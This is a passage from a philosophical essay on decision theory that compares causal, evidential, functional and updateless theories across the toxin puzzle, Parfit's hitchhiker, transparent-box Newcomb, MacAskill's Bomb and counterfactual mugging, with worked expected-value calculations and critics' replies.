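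The couch example shows that being bound to drink would be worthwhile, which Kavka never denied. Gauthier judges the whole course of action (intending and then drinking) by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy objects that we should then judge the act of drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and drinking has the worse outcome. A rational course of action could therefore contain an irrational act, as in Parfit's rational irrationality.

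Levy also complains that Gauthier gives no reason why the verdict on the course should override the verdict on the act. This is a little unfair, since Gauthier does argue that if we judge each act separately, people who reason correctly will do worse by their own standards than they need to. But Gauthier admits that this result does not make a theory inconsistent, and Parfit had already accepted the result, so someone who agrees with Parfit need not give up the theory.

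### When a good assurance has bad luck

The 1994 test has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with another farming story. If neither of us helps the other, I get 5 and you get 9. If you help me and I do not return the help, I get 10 and you get nothing. If I do return it, you get 10, and I have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. You must decide whether to help me before either of us knows which I would get.

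Promising to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to me, which is better than the 5 I would get by saying nothing. But if I am unlucky, keeping the promise leaves me with 0, which is worse than if I had said nothing, so Gauthier's test rules out helping. Knowing this beforehand, I can sincerely promise to help only if I am lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to you, but you can get 9 by working alone, so you refuse and I end up with 5.

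A UDT farmer would help even after bad luck, because the policy of always helping is worth 6.4, compared with 5 for helping only when lucky. Gauthier once held a similar view, that an agent should honour an assurance if giving it was rational given what they knew at the time. He gave this up because it can require people to persist with a plan after learning that it has failed. This troubled him most in the case of threats.

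Gauthier tries to recover some of the loss by letting agents adopt general policies of giving assurances. The unlucky farmer can then ask whether the policy as a whole has left them better off than having none. The farmer loses 5 through bad luck and gains an average of 1.4 from each bargain, so it would take about four other bargains to make up for one unlucky one. This might suit a farmer who trades help every year, but it doesn't help someone who faces the choice only once. Gauthier concedes that no account of rational choice can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in time.

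### Resolute choice, and a traveller who made no plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen distinguished several ways of handling plans. A myopic agent adopts whatever plan looks best now, without asking whether they will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts their own later choices, as in backward induction, and adopts only plans they will still want to follow later. The sophisticated traveller therefore rejects "pay on arrival" and stays in the desert. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best overall and later carries it out because they resolved to, even when something else then looks better.

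The resolute traveller pays because they resolved in the desert to pay. McClennen's practical argument for this is that resolute agents coordinate with their later selves, and so do better by their own standards than sophisticated agents, who can only work around what they expect to do. Resolute choice can allow an agent to reconsider after a surprise. Levy's version of the principle applies only if circumstances are as the agent expected when they formed the intention, so a traveller who arrived to find their family in urgent need of the $1,000 could reconsider.

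A resolute agent, unlike a UDT agent, must have actually adopted a plan to have a reason to follow it. Suppose a driver finds a traveller unconscious, predicts from the traveller's diary that they will pay, and takes them to town, where they wake up and learn what happened. The traveller never resolved to pay, so McClennen's theory gives them no reason to do so. A driver who understood this would have left them by the road. A UDT agent would pay, because it follows the policy that would have been best, even if it had never thought about the matter. Greene notes that McClennen allowed in a footnote that what an agent *would* have resolved might also count, but did not develop the idea.

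Even if an agent does make a resolution, it may do so too late. Greene imagines two psychologists. The first gives $1 billion to people she expects to accept an offer of $1,000, and the second later gives $1 million to people he expects to refuse it. Someone who first thinks about the offer between the two predictions will resolve to refuse, since only the million can still depend on that resolution. But people who refuse will usually have missed the billion. A UDT agent accepts the $1,000, because both predictions depend on its policy.

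Greene's own theory, inceptive maximisation, avoids both problems by selecting the plan that would have had the best causal effects if the agent had considered it at the beginning, preferably the beginning of everything. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) is closer still to UDT. Under it, an agent follows the strategy they would have chosen with their initial probabilities, before they had any evidence. Greene objects that an agent with no evidence would not know whether the driver had already made the forecast. If they thought there was less than about one chance in a thousand that it was still to come, they would not plan to pay even a driver who forecasts almost perfectly. This objection is good if the agent considers only what a strategy can cause, but it does not apply to UDT, in which an accurate forecast varies with the policy even if the forecast came first.

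McClennen's requirement has an attraction that these theories lack. The resolute traveller pays because they made a plan and benefited from it. It is harder to explain to the traveller who woke up in town why a plan they never made should cost them $1,000.

### Acting from where one now stands

The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that plans matter to rational agents but denies that you should drink the toxin. Plans let us coordinate with other people and with ourselves over time, and they would be useless if we reconsidered them at every moment. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he seeks a middle position between sophistication and resolution. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman objects that resolute agents are too rigid to respond when their ranking of the options changes, and that sophisticated agents cannot explain why we should sometimes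 stick to a plan despite such a change.

Temptation is the clearest case for sticking to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for a decent retirement. In advance, they prefer the larger reward of a comfortable old age to small indulgences now. But people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so each time they could save, they prefer one more indulgence. They may never save anything, even though at almost all other times they wish they would.

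Bratman proposes asking how the agent will feel when they look back. The saver would regret giving in and be glad to have held out, which is a reason to hold out. You would not regret not drinking the toxin, since you would have the million and your health. The traveller would not regret keeping the $1,000 either, so by this test they should keep the money.

The test is based on Bratman's objection to resolute choice, which is that an agent always acts at a particular time and controls only what happens from then on. Schwarz's defence of CDT is similar. Bratman also holds that you cannot rationally settle on a plan if you expect that you ought to abandon it when the time comes. Together these views imply that the traveller cannot rationally intend to pay, and Bratman likewise accepts that one cannot rationally intend to drink the toxin.

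His treatment of temptation is convincing because the saver's preference changes and later changes back. The traveller, however, already wanted to be rescued without paying while in the desert, and will still want that next week. But the test doesn't independently support the view that the traveller should keep the money, because looking back and holding the rescue fixed is CDT's comparison, which defenders of UDT reject.

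Bratman's view still allows some travellers to get home. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that it can be reasonable not to reconsider a plan if the agent is acting from a generally useful habit and does not stop to deliberate. A traveller with such a habit might hand over the money as automatically as most people pay a restaurant bill, and a driver could rely on that. But if the traveller did stop to think, the habit would not make paying the better choice. Bratman limits his view in this way to avoid "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

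### Judging an act as part of a whole

Chrisoula Andreou surveys these arguments in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, beginning with a dilemma. If you prefer the option you are committed to, the commitment seems redundant, and if you prefer another option, keeping the commitment seems irrational. Yet commitment problems call for commitments that you keep even when you prefer another option. Precommitment devices can help, but they are not always easy to find, and a procrastinator may put off setting one up. If resoluteness is rational, setting up such a device may be a roundabout way to get what you could have by keeping to your plan.

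Andreou separates two kinds of argument for resoluteness. Some writers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. This supports the traveller who pays without reopening the question, but offers little support for paying to a traveller who has already reopened it at the cash machine. Others, like Gauthier, argue that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one does not prefer. That would support paying after full reflection.

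Andreou suspects that the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating is too simple, because what a person is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond it. The traveller at the cash machine is withdrawing money, but is also completing an exchange that began in the desert. We can evaluate such an act as a whole or as it unfolds. She argues that acts and ways of deliberating will not receive conflicting verdicts if we evaluate both in the same way.

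This helps with Levy's objection to Gauthier. The whole exchange is worth $999,000 to the traveller, and so is the way of deliberating that makes it possible. From the moment of arrival, paying costs $1,000, and so does continuing to deliberate in a way that leads to paying. The apparent conflict between a rational course and an irrational act comes from evaluating the course as a whole but the act from the moment of arrival. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay still has to explain why the whole exchange is the right thing to evaluate when only the payment remains. Even with such an explanation, the argument would not support keeping every promise. A traveller who had offered $2,000,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000 could evaluate the whole exchange and still have good reason to back out.

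## Transparent boxes and a visible bomb: paying when the outcome is already known

In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, as in the toxin puzzle, the agent has promised nothing and owes nobody a favour. Only the prediction connects the agent's later sacrifice with the earlier benefit.

### A million dollars in plain view

Yudkowsky and Soares take this version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. As in the standard version, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, but here the agent can see into both before choosing. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects that the agent would take only box B after seeing that both boxes are full. Should an agent who sees two full boxes leave the $1,000 behind?

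Each part of the problem corresponds to a part of the hitchhiker case:

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver | The predictor |
| The driver rescues the traveller | The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B |
| The driver leaves the traveller in the desert | The predictor leaves box B empty |
| The traveller sees that they are in town | The agent sees two full boxes |
| The traveller pays $1,000 | The agent leaves $1,000 in box A |

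One difference is that an agent who finds box B empty can still take the $1,000 in box A, while a traveller in the desert has nothing left to choose. This turns out not to matter. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who would leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes, but take it if box B were empty, can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and an agent who always takes both boxes can expect

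0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The difference is $979,010, the same as the advantage of being a payer in the desert. The general condition, (*h* − *f*)*V* > *hc*, also applies here, where *h* is now the chance that the predictor fills box B for an agent who would leave the $1,000, and *f* is the chance that it does so for an agent who would take it.

Agents who follow CDT or EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 once they see the full boxes, and take both boxes. An agent who follows FDT takes only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people side with CDT and EDT here, even though many of those people think the traveller should pay. They suggest that we picture money left in a box in one case and a death in the desert in the other. The hitchhiker case also has moral overtones, because a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved their life. Yudkowsky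 and Soares conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are so sensitive to how a case is described.

But the moral difference is real, because a driver who isn't paid loses something, and a traveller who cares about that has a reason to pay. The agent in front of the boxes has no such reason, so one can consistently pay the driver out of gratitude and take both boxes. However, an intuition that comes from gratitude is no evidence for FDT, which is supposed to recommend paying even if the traveller feels no gratitude.

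Some people do have the intuition that FDT relies on. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They argued that committing to take one box makes it likely that the million will be there. Schwarz finds this most convincing if the agent knows about the problem before the predictor makes her forecast. An agent who first hears of it while looking at the money has made no such commitment.

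### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lack of a commitment makes no difference. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box if they had advance notice. They say that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Parfit would reject this step, since he thought it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

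Their next argument concerns the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An agent who follows EDT violates this principle. Blindfolded, they would take only box B and could expect $990,000, but if they could see the contents, they would take both boxes and could expect $11,000. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, they should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to see inside the boxes. An agent who follows FDT takes one box either way, so they gain nothing from a blindfold. This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't apply to CDT, whose followers take both boxes whether or not they can see.

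The argument from utility applies to both CDT and EDT. Predictors can work out that their followers take both boxes, so these agents nearly always find box B empty, while followers of FDT nearly always find it full. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this one. They say everybody would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. They find it absurd that the correct theory might be one that people should hide from those they love. Parfit accepted that possibility when he allowed that a true theory could be self-effacing.

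### A bomb in the left-hand box

In each case so far, an agent who follows the best policy gives up $1,000 but is left with something far more valuable. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal.

You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and left it empty if she expected you to take Left. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever again predict what you do or respond to it.

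FDT recommends taking Left. If your decision procedure returned "Left" on seeing a bomb, the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, so the box would be empty and you would save $100.

Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb, you will see one only if the predictor makes a mistake, so the policy has an expected cost of *D* × 10⁻²⁴. The policy of taking Right when you see a bomb costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. If *D* is $10 billion, the expected cost of taking Left is a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. People accept much greater risks than this when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

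MacAskill's objection rests on the fact that you can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best result when you know for certain what each act will bring. Here you know that taking Left will kill you and taking Right will cost $100, so there are no uncertain outcomes to average. The predictor's error rate measures how unlikely it was that someone who takes Left would be in this position, but once you are in it, taking Left cannot make it any less likely. MacAskill thinks the recommendation to take Left is far less plausible than the worst recommendation that CDT or EDT makes.

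Abram Demski, who had read a draft, replied beneath the essay. He compared MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and then says the bet was irrational. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across all the possible outcomes. A person who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there at the odds MacAskill stipulates.

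The gambler is an imperfect comparison, because by the time they complain they have nothing left to decide. A closer comparison is a gambler who has lost but could still leave without honoring the bet, in a casino that offers such odds only to people it expects to honor them. This gambler faces the hitchhiker's problem, except that honoring the bet means dying rather than losing money.

MacAskill also doubts that anyone should judge acts by the probabilities they started with. Suppose you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then taste both and prefer hummus. Your starting probabilities favoured avocado, yet you should obviously order hummus. Demski answers that even by the starting probabilities, the best policy was to order whichever you turned out to prefer. An updateless agent responds to evidence here, as it does with the balls in Dai's urn. Bomb is different only because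 somebody else's forecast depends on how the agent responds.

Dai commented on the essay too, and pointed out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left, as anyone would. A bomb would then mean the predictor had made a mistake, and UDT would recommend Right. But if the simulation saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person might then take Right, reasoning that a simulation has nothing to lose because it ends as soon as it chooses, whereas a real person who takes Left will burn.

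UDT cannot recommend this, because it assigns value to whole world histories without marking anyone in them as "me", so its followers have to care about their copies as they care about themselves. Dai conceded that this is a problem if the theory is meant for humans, who are plausibly selfish in this way, but not if it is meant for AI systems, which nobody needs to build with such values. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would have wanted, before opening their eyes, to be bound to take Left. Dai agreed, but thought the person could answer that they had not been bound. Dai did not know how to refute that.

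A later defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), relies on the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. Critics can accept that dependence and still deny that it should guide someone who can see the bomb.

Bomb differs from the hitchhiker in a way that allows a compromise. The traveller in town is much better off for having a policy of paying, since the policy was meant to get them there. The person who would take Left and sees a bomb is in the one position where that policy is a disaster. Under Gauthier's test for honouring an assurance, an agent follows through only if they are better off than if they had never had the policy. Someone who applied this test would pay the driver. They would also leave the $1,000 in box A, because without that policy they would probably have found box B empty. They would refuse the bomb, because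 the policy of taking Left would have left them worse off. The predictor would foresee the refusal, so they would have to pay $100 for Right, but this is a small loss to accept for a theory that never recommends burning to death to save $100.

### Schwarz's case against having children

Schwarz reached similar conclusions in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a year before MacAskill. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a later account of the theory, appeared in a leading journal.

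In one of Schwarz's examples, a person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably not have tried it on someone who refuses. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks, since the threat has already arrived and the victim's choice can't undo it. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the blogger Heighn replies with the same kind of calculation as in Bomb. If the blackmailer errs only once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) cases, people who pay are almost certain to lose $1, while people who refuse have a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. Schwarz had already granted that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

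He therefore argues that whether followers of FDT do better depends on how we measure success. If we compare two agents who are both looking at two full boxes, the follower of CDT leaves with $1,000 more. The same is true if both are looking at an empty box B and the follower of FDT leaves box A behind, although the predictor in Drescher's version gives them no reason to do that. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if we also count their better chance of finding the box full.

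His case Procreation is meant to show that followers of FDT can do worse even then. Someone is deciding whether to have a child. They know that having one would make their life miserable, though still better than never having existed. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the father would probably have had none, and this person would not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child. A follower of CDT already exists whatever they choose, so they stay childless and have a much better life.

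A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the family line in the story could never have begun. If every ancestor had a child only because their own father faced the same choice, the first ancestor had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that his cases involve only probable connections, so none of them is impossible. This seems right, because one unusual ancestor is enough to start the line.

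There is a better reply, which is that Schwarz changes the child's theory without changing the father's:

| | Father follows FDT | Father follows the child's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Child follows CDT | exists and is happy | probably never exists |
| Child follows FDT | exists and is miserable | exists and is miserable |

In the middle column, the father makes the sacrifice whatever theory the child will follow, so a child who follows CDT benefits from it while refusing to make the same sacrifice. In terms of the general condition, *h* equals *f*, and a hitchhiker never gains by being a payer when the driver rescues everybody. In the right-hand column, *h* is greater than *f*, and following FDT gives the child a poor life instead of no life.

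This reply does not fully rescue FDT, because people can know which column they are in. A person who knows that their father followed FDT, and would have done so whatever they did, will be better off childless. Under FDT, they cannot decide on that basis. They must imagine the theory returning a different answer everywhere, for their father as well as for themselves. Schwarz considers this stranger than asking, as an engineer designing an agent would, which dispositions would benefit it.

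### Does doing better show that a choice is rational?

The standard CDT reply to the argument from utility is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that one can invent a situation that rewards any theory, however bad. For example, a predictor could give money only to people who always choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and their wealth would not make them rational. But we know that the alphabetical rule is bad because it does badly in most other situations, and nobody has established the same about FDT. Calling one-boxers irrational at this point therefore assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The alphabetical predictor also rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for which boxes they will take.

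Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish fair problems from unfair ones. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. It would be unfair to pay people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could not think of a fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they also could not define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows FDT and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but followers of FDT always receive it and followers of other theories may escape.

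Schwarz complains that this standard suits FDT because rival theories disagree about what an outcome depends on. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. MacAskill similarly objects that followers of each theory can claim to get the most expected utility, because each theory calculates it differently.

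These criticisms are effective against the claim that FDT does best in every fair problem. But some comparisons do not depend on any decision theory. If a thousand people who would leave the $1,000 and a thousand who would take it visit the same 99% accurate predictor, everyone can agree that the first group will end up richer. They disagree about whether this is relevant to judging the act of leaving the money.

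MacAskill says it does not. He distinguishes what makes an act right from which procedure people should follow. In chess, whoever gives checkmate wins, but a player who wants to win should follow rules such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, CDT can be the standard for judging acts even if people do better by reasoning in some other way. Like Parfit, he judges a person's character separately from their acts, and he suggests applying CDT to both. The best character then depends on the world. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, MacAskill would hope that his daughter followed any other theory.

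Most philosophers who write on Newcomb's problem agree with MacAskill that rationality applies primarily to choices. According to a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection of essays, most of the contributors hold this view, while Andreou and Greene explore the view that rationality applies to dispositions to choose.

Greene thinks this debate should start with success. Most theorists start instead from principles that seem obvious on their own, such as "choose what is best from now on", and only later ask how people who follow them will fare. In the theory of knowledge, reliabilists hold that a good way of forming beliefs is one that tends to produce true beliefs. Greene similarly proposes that a good way of choosing is one that tends to produce what the agent values, given what the agent believes. Rationality would then help explain why some people do better than others. He predicts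 that, given enough time and varied enough surroundings, people will move towards principles that meet this standard.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in the 1970s that the wealth of one-boxers does not support EDT, because EDT's followers also end up poor if they learn what is in the opaque box before deciding about the $1,000. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that EDT's success in the standard problem does not vindicate it, because that success does not generalise. A theory that makes people rich in one problem has to be tested on others too, and Bomb is a severe test. Applying Greene's standard to Bomb means deciding whether to average over everyone who might face the predictor or only those who see a bomb. People who would take Left do better than the rest in the larger group and much worse in the smaller one.

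Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) is an early attempt to compare the theories by simulation. FDT competes directly against other theories in an evolving population, and Topper reports that it performed well, including in some classical problems of game theory. Simulations like this make the theory more concrete, but the value of a disposition to cooperate depends largely on which games the programmer chooses and how well the programmer lets members of the population predict one another.

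Schwarz doubts that evolution would favour FDT, because evolution could get the same results by changing what agents want. The traveller, for example, could come to value keeping their word. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. That agent would still take both boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

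### Teaching a theory to everyone

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) tries to make these disputes about success more precise. He points out that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He measures the performance of a theory *d* by E(U(*d*)), the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow *d*, perhaps through education.

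Sjölander then proves an optimality theorem for a new theory, personal decision theory, which recommends the act that would have the best effects for the person choosing. CDT, as he defines it, recommends the act that would have the best effects on average across the population. If smoking suits most people but harms a minority, everyone smokes under CDT, while the minority abstains under personal decision theory.

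The theorem states that no theory does better on this measure if two assumptions hold. People must have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to calculate, and a person's theory must affect their welfare only through the acts it leads to. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT.

Newcomb's problem can violate the assumption about welfare. If the predictor responds to how people make decisions, teaching them a different theory will change what she puts in the box as well as what they take. Sjölander therefore compares the theories directly. Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and Δ the amount by which teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. He assumes that she is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. CDT then does better only if

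Δ < *x*/*z*.

With the usual sums, *x*/*z* is 0.001, so EDT does better if the choice of theory changes the chance of that forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor looks only at things like age and education, which a new theory would not change, Δ is zero and CDT does better.

This measure gives the father in Procreation the same theory as the child, as in the right-hand column of the table above. But it does not settle whether the person in front of the boxes should leave the $1,000. Teaching people a theory before the predictor makes her forecast is a kind of precommitment, which CDT already recommends. A policy-maker who followed CDT could therefore accept Sjölander's formula, teach everybody to take one box, and still take both if they ever faced the boxes themselves.

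### How anyone could predict so well

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because people do not ask how the predictor works. A real predictor could rely only on statistical patterns in facts such as people's age, school grades or place of birth and still be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly rational in such cases.

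MacAskill had used a similar case against FDT. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where you come from. She isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the theory was supposed to explain why one-boxing is right. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in this case, which would mean agreeing with Neal about realistic predictors.

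MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation must change abruptly at some point between a crude predictor of this kind and one that simulates you. Demski answers that every theory has such thresholds, because a tiny change in expected value can change which option is best.

Neal's answer changes when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that the predictor could be this accurate only by simulating each participant's thoughts. If a mind is whatever performs the right functions, the simulation would be conscious, and participants could not tell whether they were simulated or real. CDT would then recommend taking one box, because a simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to fill it. If you think you are equally likely to be either, and the simulation cares about how much money the real participant gets, taking one box has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a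 50% chance of losing $1,000. On average, it is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

Neal's definition of a Newcomb problem requires that participants not know the prediction. This excludes transparent boxes, but the same reasoning can apply to them. To find out what you would do on seeing two full boxes, the predictor has to show your simulation two full boxes. Seeing the million therefore does not prove that you are real, and a follower of CDT who cared about the real participant would leave the $1,000.

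In Bomb, CDT's recommendation depends on which box you expect to take. Suppose the simulation saw a bomb and you care about the real person's money and life, whether you are that person or the simulation. If you expect to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so seeing one means you are almost certainly the simulation and can safely take Left. If you expect to take Right, the real person will see a bomb too, so you may well be real and Left is too dangerous. Whichever box you expect to take is therefore the best choice by CDT's standards, but only Left saves the $100.

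## Counterfactual mugging: paying after losing a coin toss

Counterfactual mugging is less comfortable for defenders of UDT than the bomb case. Half of the people with the best policy pay and get nothing back, whereas the policy of taking the box with the bomb almost never harms the people who follow it.

The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version Yudkowsky gave later that year in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a predictor known to be honest tells you that she has just tossed a fair coin. She decided before the toss that if it landed heads, she would ask you for $1,000. If it landed tails, she would give you $1,000,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid after heads. The coin landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay her.

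| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy, even if the predictor isn't very good. If *h* and *f* are now the chances that a payer and a refuser get the prize *V* after tails, paying the price *c* is the better policy when (*h* − *f*)*V* > *c*. This is the hitchhiker's condition with *c* in place of *hc*, because a payer loses the $1,000 after heads however good the predictor is. The break-even accuracy is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If the predictor never makes mistakes, paying is the better policy unless the chance of heads is above about 99.9%.

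Once you know the coin landed heads, only the first column of figures matters, and refusing is better by $1,000. Paying cannot cause anything good, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT does too, because paying is evidence only about what would have happened after tails, and you know tails did not come up. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts and reports that UDT recommends paying.

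Yudkowsky thought that "yes" was the only consistent answer but admitted he had no general theory that gave it. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but could not say formally what that meant. Dai's first post on UDT appeared less than a month later and included a program for this case. Like the hitchhiker's program, it still includes in its sum the outcome that the agent has ruled out.

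The problem would be easier if the offer were repeated. An agent that expected many such offers, each with a new toss, would gain by becoming one that pays, and CDT could recommend the change. Nesov therefore stipulates that you will never meet the predictor again and that you hear about the game only after the toss, when it is too late to sign a contract.

### What the payer has received

Unlike the traveller in town, who is alive because of a policy of paying, the person who pays after heads has received nothing and never will. We saw that someone could use Gauthier's test to justify paying the driver but refusing the bomb. That person would refuse to pay here too, because after heads a policy of paying leaves them $1,000 worse off than having no such policy. The predictor would foresee this and give them nothing after tails. The compromise cost $100 in Bomb, but here it costs $499,500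 on average.

A commenter on Nesov's post offered an example to make paying seem natural. Two tickets remain in a lottery, and one of them will win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. But others replied that Bob is a friend whose help you may want again, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you were not someone who would repay him. As with the driver, gratitude and future dealings could explain the intuition that you should pay.

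*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game with the same structure but no mysterious stranger. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who then estimates the probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero, so if she updates on her card, she shows it. But if Bob knows that she reasons this way, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever it is, for an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob's estimate stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

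When Alice holds a low card and keeps it hidden, she gives up 25 cents for the sake of what would have happened if she had drawn a high one. This seems much less strange than handing $1,000 to a stranger, although it is the same kind of sacrifice. The strategy works only if Bob understands how Alice decides.

### Keeping a commitment one never made

McClennen's resolute agent has no reason to pay after heads, because they never resolved to pay. There are several ways someone who doesn't already follow UDT might come to act as it recommends, and they do not all lead to the same behaviour.

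Nobody can foresee every strange offer, but a person can make a general commitment today to act from now on as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act if they had thought of the case in time. This covers muggings in which the coin is tossed later, but not a toss whose result they already knew when they made the commitment, since committing to pay would then have looked like a plain loss.

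Another reason to pay is that you care about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails. Suppose you value a dollar there at *w* times a dollar here. You should pay if *w* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, so even slight concern for that world is enough. If the prize were only $1,001, you would have to care about that world almost as much as your own, whereas a UDT agent would pay for either prize.

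As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, you might also suspect that you are the predictor's simulation, in which case paying wins the real you a million. This conflicts with the stipulation that she is honest, because she would be telling the simulation that the coin had landed heads when it had landed tails. It also makes the answer depend on how many simulations she runs. Suppose the payment is $101 and the prize is $100, so a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. If she runs one simulation after tails, you are equally likely to be real or simulated, and paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $101 = −$0.50. If she runs two, you have a two-thirds chance of being simulated, and paying seems to be worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33, so you would pay even though the policy loses money on average.

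Finally, one can adopt UDT because each of its rivals does badly in some case, as CDT and EDT do in Parfit's hitchhiker. This reason supports paying in every version of the mugging, including those that the other reasons do not cover. But it is weak by itself, because UDT also recommends some acts that look terrible, and the faults of other theories do not make those acts right.

A recent reading of UDT and FDT, which grew out of the idea of a general commitment, treats them as descriptions of a single commitment rather than as rival accounts of rational choice. On this reading, everyone should commit as soon as possible to always doing what it would have been good to have committed to. A person who pays after heads can then accept that paying is irrational, as CDT implies, and wish they could keep the money, but still consider themselves bound. This applies Parfit's idea of rational irrationality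 to every case at once, without claiming that our choices influence the past.

It is doubtful that people can make such a commitment just by thinking, since Kavka argued that we cannot intend at will to do what we will have no reason to do. The proposal also depends on what "would have been good" means, because a commitment can look good or bad given what one knows when making it.

### Choosing an earlier standpoint

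The obvious standpoint for evaluating the hitchhiker's policy is the hitchhiker's own position in the desert. In the mugging, you learn about the offer and the result of the toss in the same conversation. The policy's expected value of $499,500 is calculated from the standpoint of someone who knows the rules but not the result, and you were never in that position.

It is hard to say how far back such a standpoint should be. Your childhood self knew much less than you do and may have held religious beliefs that you now reject, so you have little reason to carry out that child's plans. An agent with no experience would know even less, and it is unclear whether it would know any logic. You could instead keep your present knowledge of the game and ignore the result of the toss, but you would then need a rule for deciding which facts to ignore.

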